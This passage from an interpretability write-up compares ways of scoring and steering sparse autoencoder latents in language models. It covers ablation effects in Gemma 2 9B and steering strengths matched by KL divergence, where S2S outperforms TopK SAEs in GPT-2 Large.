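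A latent's activity is also a poor guide to its effect on the output. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* gives an example from Gemma 2 9B, which assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent that one statistical method ranked first hardly changed this probability. Ablating the latent ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403, although that edit was only a quarter as large.

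Across four pairs of models and SAEs, first-order predictions from gradients gave the correct sign of the effect for 91–97% of single-latent ablations that had any effect. Predictions from how activity varied with the output on ordinary text were right for only 17–35%. This supports Duan's use of a first-order formula for small edits, at least for effects on the output, which don't depend on a later SAE's threshold.

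### Comparing edits at an equal change in output

Two edits with the same coefficient can change the output by very different amounts. Chalnev and colleagues therefore chose strengths that raised the loss equally. Kaneko and colleagues instead matched the size of the change in the output distribution, whether or not it made the predictions worse.

For each method, they increase the steering strength α until

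D(α) = average KL(p_0 ‖ p_α)

reaches a set value. Here p_α is the distribution over next tokens at strength α, and p_0 comes from the same setup with steering turned off. Their main comparison uses 0.05 nats per token, where a nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms.

For example, suppose edits A and B both have strength 4. A shifts sentiment by 0.10 with a divergence of 0.0125, and B shifts it by 0.15 with a divergence of 0.05. For small edits, divergence grows roughly with the square of the strength, so doubling A's strength raises its divergence to about 0.05. If the sentiment shift doubles too, A reaches 0.20 and is more efficient than B, since it shifts sentiment more at about the same divergence.

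The choice of p_0 matters because Kaneko and colleagues replace the stream with a decoded sparse code at every layer. In GPT-2 Large, this replacement alone changed the output by 0.083 nats for S2S and 0.137 nats for ordinary transcoders, both more than the entire steering budget of 0.05 nats. Comparing steered text with the original model would have mixed the effect of steering with this larger change from reconstruction, so they report the two separately.

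At equal output change, S2S had the largest effect in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task (sentiment or truthfulness). In GPT-2 Large, it shifted the probability of positive sentiment by 0.197, compared with 0.162 for a TopK SAE. The ranking was the same at budgets of 0.01 and 0.10.

Kaneko and colleagues point out that edits with equal divergence can have different side effects. The divergence might come from changes in sentiment for one edit and changes in punctuation for another. They also matched the divergence on fixed text but tested sentiment on 50-token continuations, where each edited model was conditioned on its own earlier output.

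The same procedure could compare layers or sites, though Kaneko and colleagues did not do this. It would show which edit produces the most of the intended effect for a given change in the output, but not whether later layers had counteracted the edit, because the researcher raises the strength until any such loss has been made up. The evidence of damping would be the strength required. If the edit vector must be half as long as the stream at layer 10 but only a tenth as long at layer 20 to change the output by 0.05 nats, the model is less sensitive to the earlier edit, and reporting only the matched results would hide that.
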